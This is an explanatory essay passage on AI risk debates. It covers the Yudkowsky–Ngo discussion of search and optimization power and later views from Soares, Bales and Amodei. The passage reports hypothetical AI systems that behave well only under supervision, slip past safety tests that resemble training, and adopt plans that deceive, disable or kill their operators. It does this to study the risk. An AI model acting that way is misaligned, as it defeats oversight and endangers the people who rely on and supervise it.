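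A simpler form of deception doesn't require the system itself to plan. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced pollution only when it detected an emissions test. The cars were following a rule that engineers had written to deceive regulators. A network could likewise learn to behave well only under supervision if its training penalized bad behavior only where graders could see it. Safety tests that resembled the training would miss the problem. Without planning, though, the network would be less able to recognize an unfamiliar test or exploit an unforeseen opportunity.

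### If researchers find no search

Wentworth suggested that a network without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That would be reassuring only if harmful steering required search, but the CoinRun agent may have reached the wrong place without searching.

Yudkowsky gave another reason in a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small changes occur all over its brain. Later the cat may catch mice just by using the adjusted responses, which work together because past failures shaped them. Someone who inspected the brain piece by piece might find no search in any of them. In a trained network, gradient descent could shape the responses as those failures do in the cat.

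Much of the discussion was about whether the danger comes from searching for plans or from wanting certain things. Ngo thought that people seek power largely because evolution rewarded it, and that a network trained to do science might be much better at it than people without sharing that drive. He imagined a system that writes plans for hypothetical situations but has no interest in carrying them out. Yudkowsky granted that such a system would be somewhat safer, but said that if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation, its plans could be as dangerous as those of an agent that wanted the result. He thought any method that reliably finds plans for a sufficiently difficult task will find plans that involve deceiving or disabling people, because such plans work.

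Yudkowsky called the dangerous process a search, but his claim was about optimization power and did not require a loop that generates and scores candidates. He asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs happen to lead to as many paperclips as possible. Like the Outcome Pump, this machine considers no options. Finding that networks contain no planner would therefore not refute his claim.

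Ngo asked whether training could make a system spend 99 percent of its effort on the task and 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing microscopic machines could be lethal if it spent even 1 percent of its time working out how to kill its operators. He is right that a small share of effort can be enough, but the power of a search does not determine which successful plan it selects. If two plans would work equally well but only one would harm people, the choice depends on whether the system's scoring gives any weight to the harm, so Ngo was right to ask what training rewards.

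Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training a machine to succeed at hard tasks makes it act as if it wants things, whatever goes on inside it. Ngo and Adam Bales, in a forthcoming paper that Thorstad quotes, argue that survival and resources are useful for "almost any final goal", and that systems with bad goals may have reasons to hide them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected in early 2026 that people making the most pessimistic predictions mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He questioned the assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal consistently, but he still considers misaligned AI a serious risk.

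Evidence that a network does no search would still be useful, because such a network would probably be worse at inventing plans unlike anything in its training. But an agent that works by trial and error can search even if no single pass through the network does, and examining the weights would not reveal that search.
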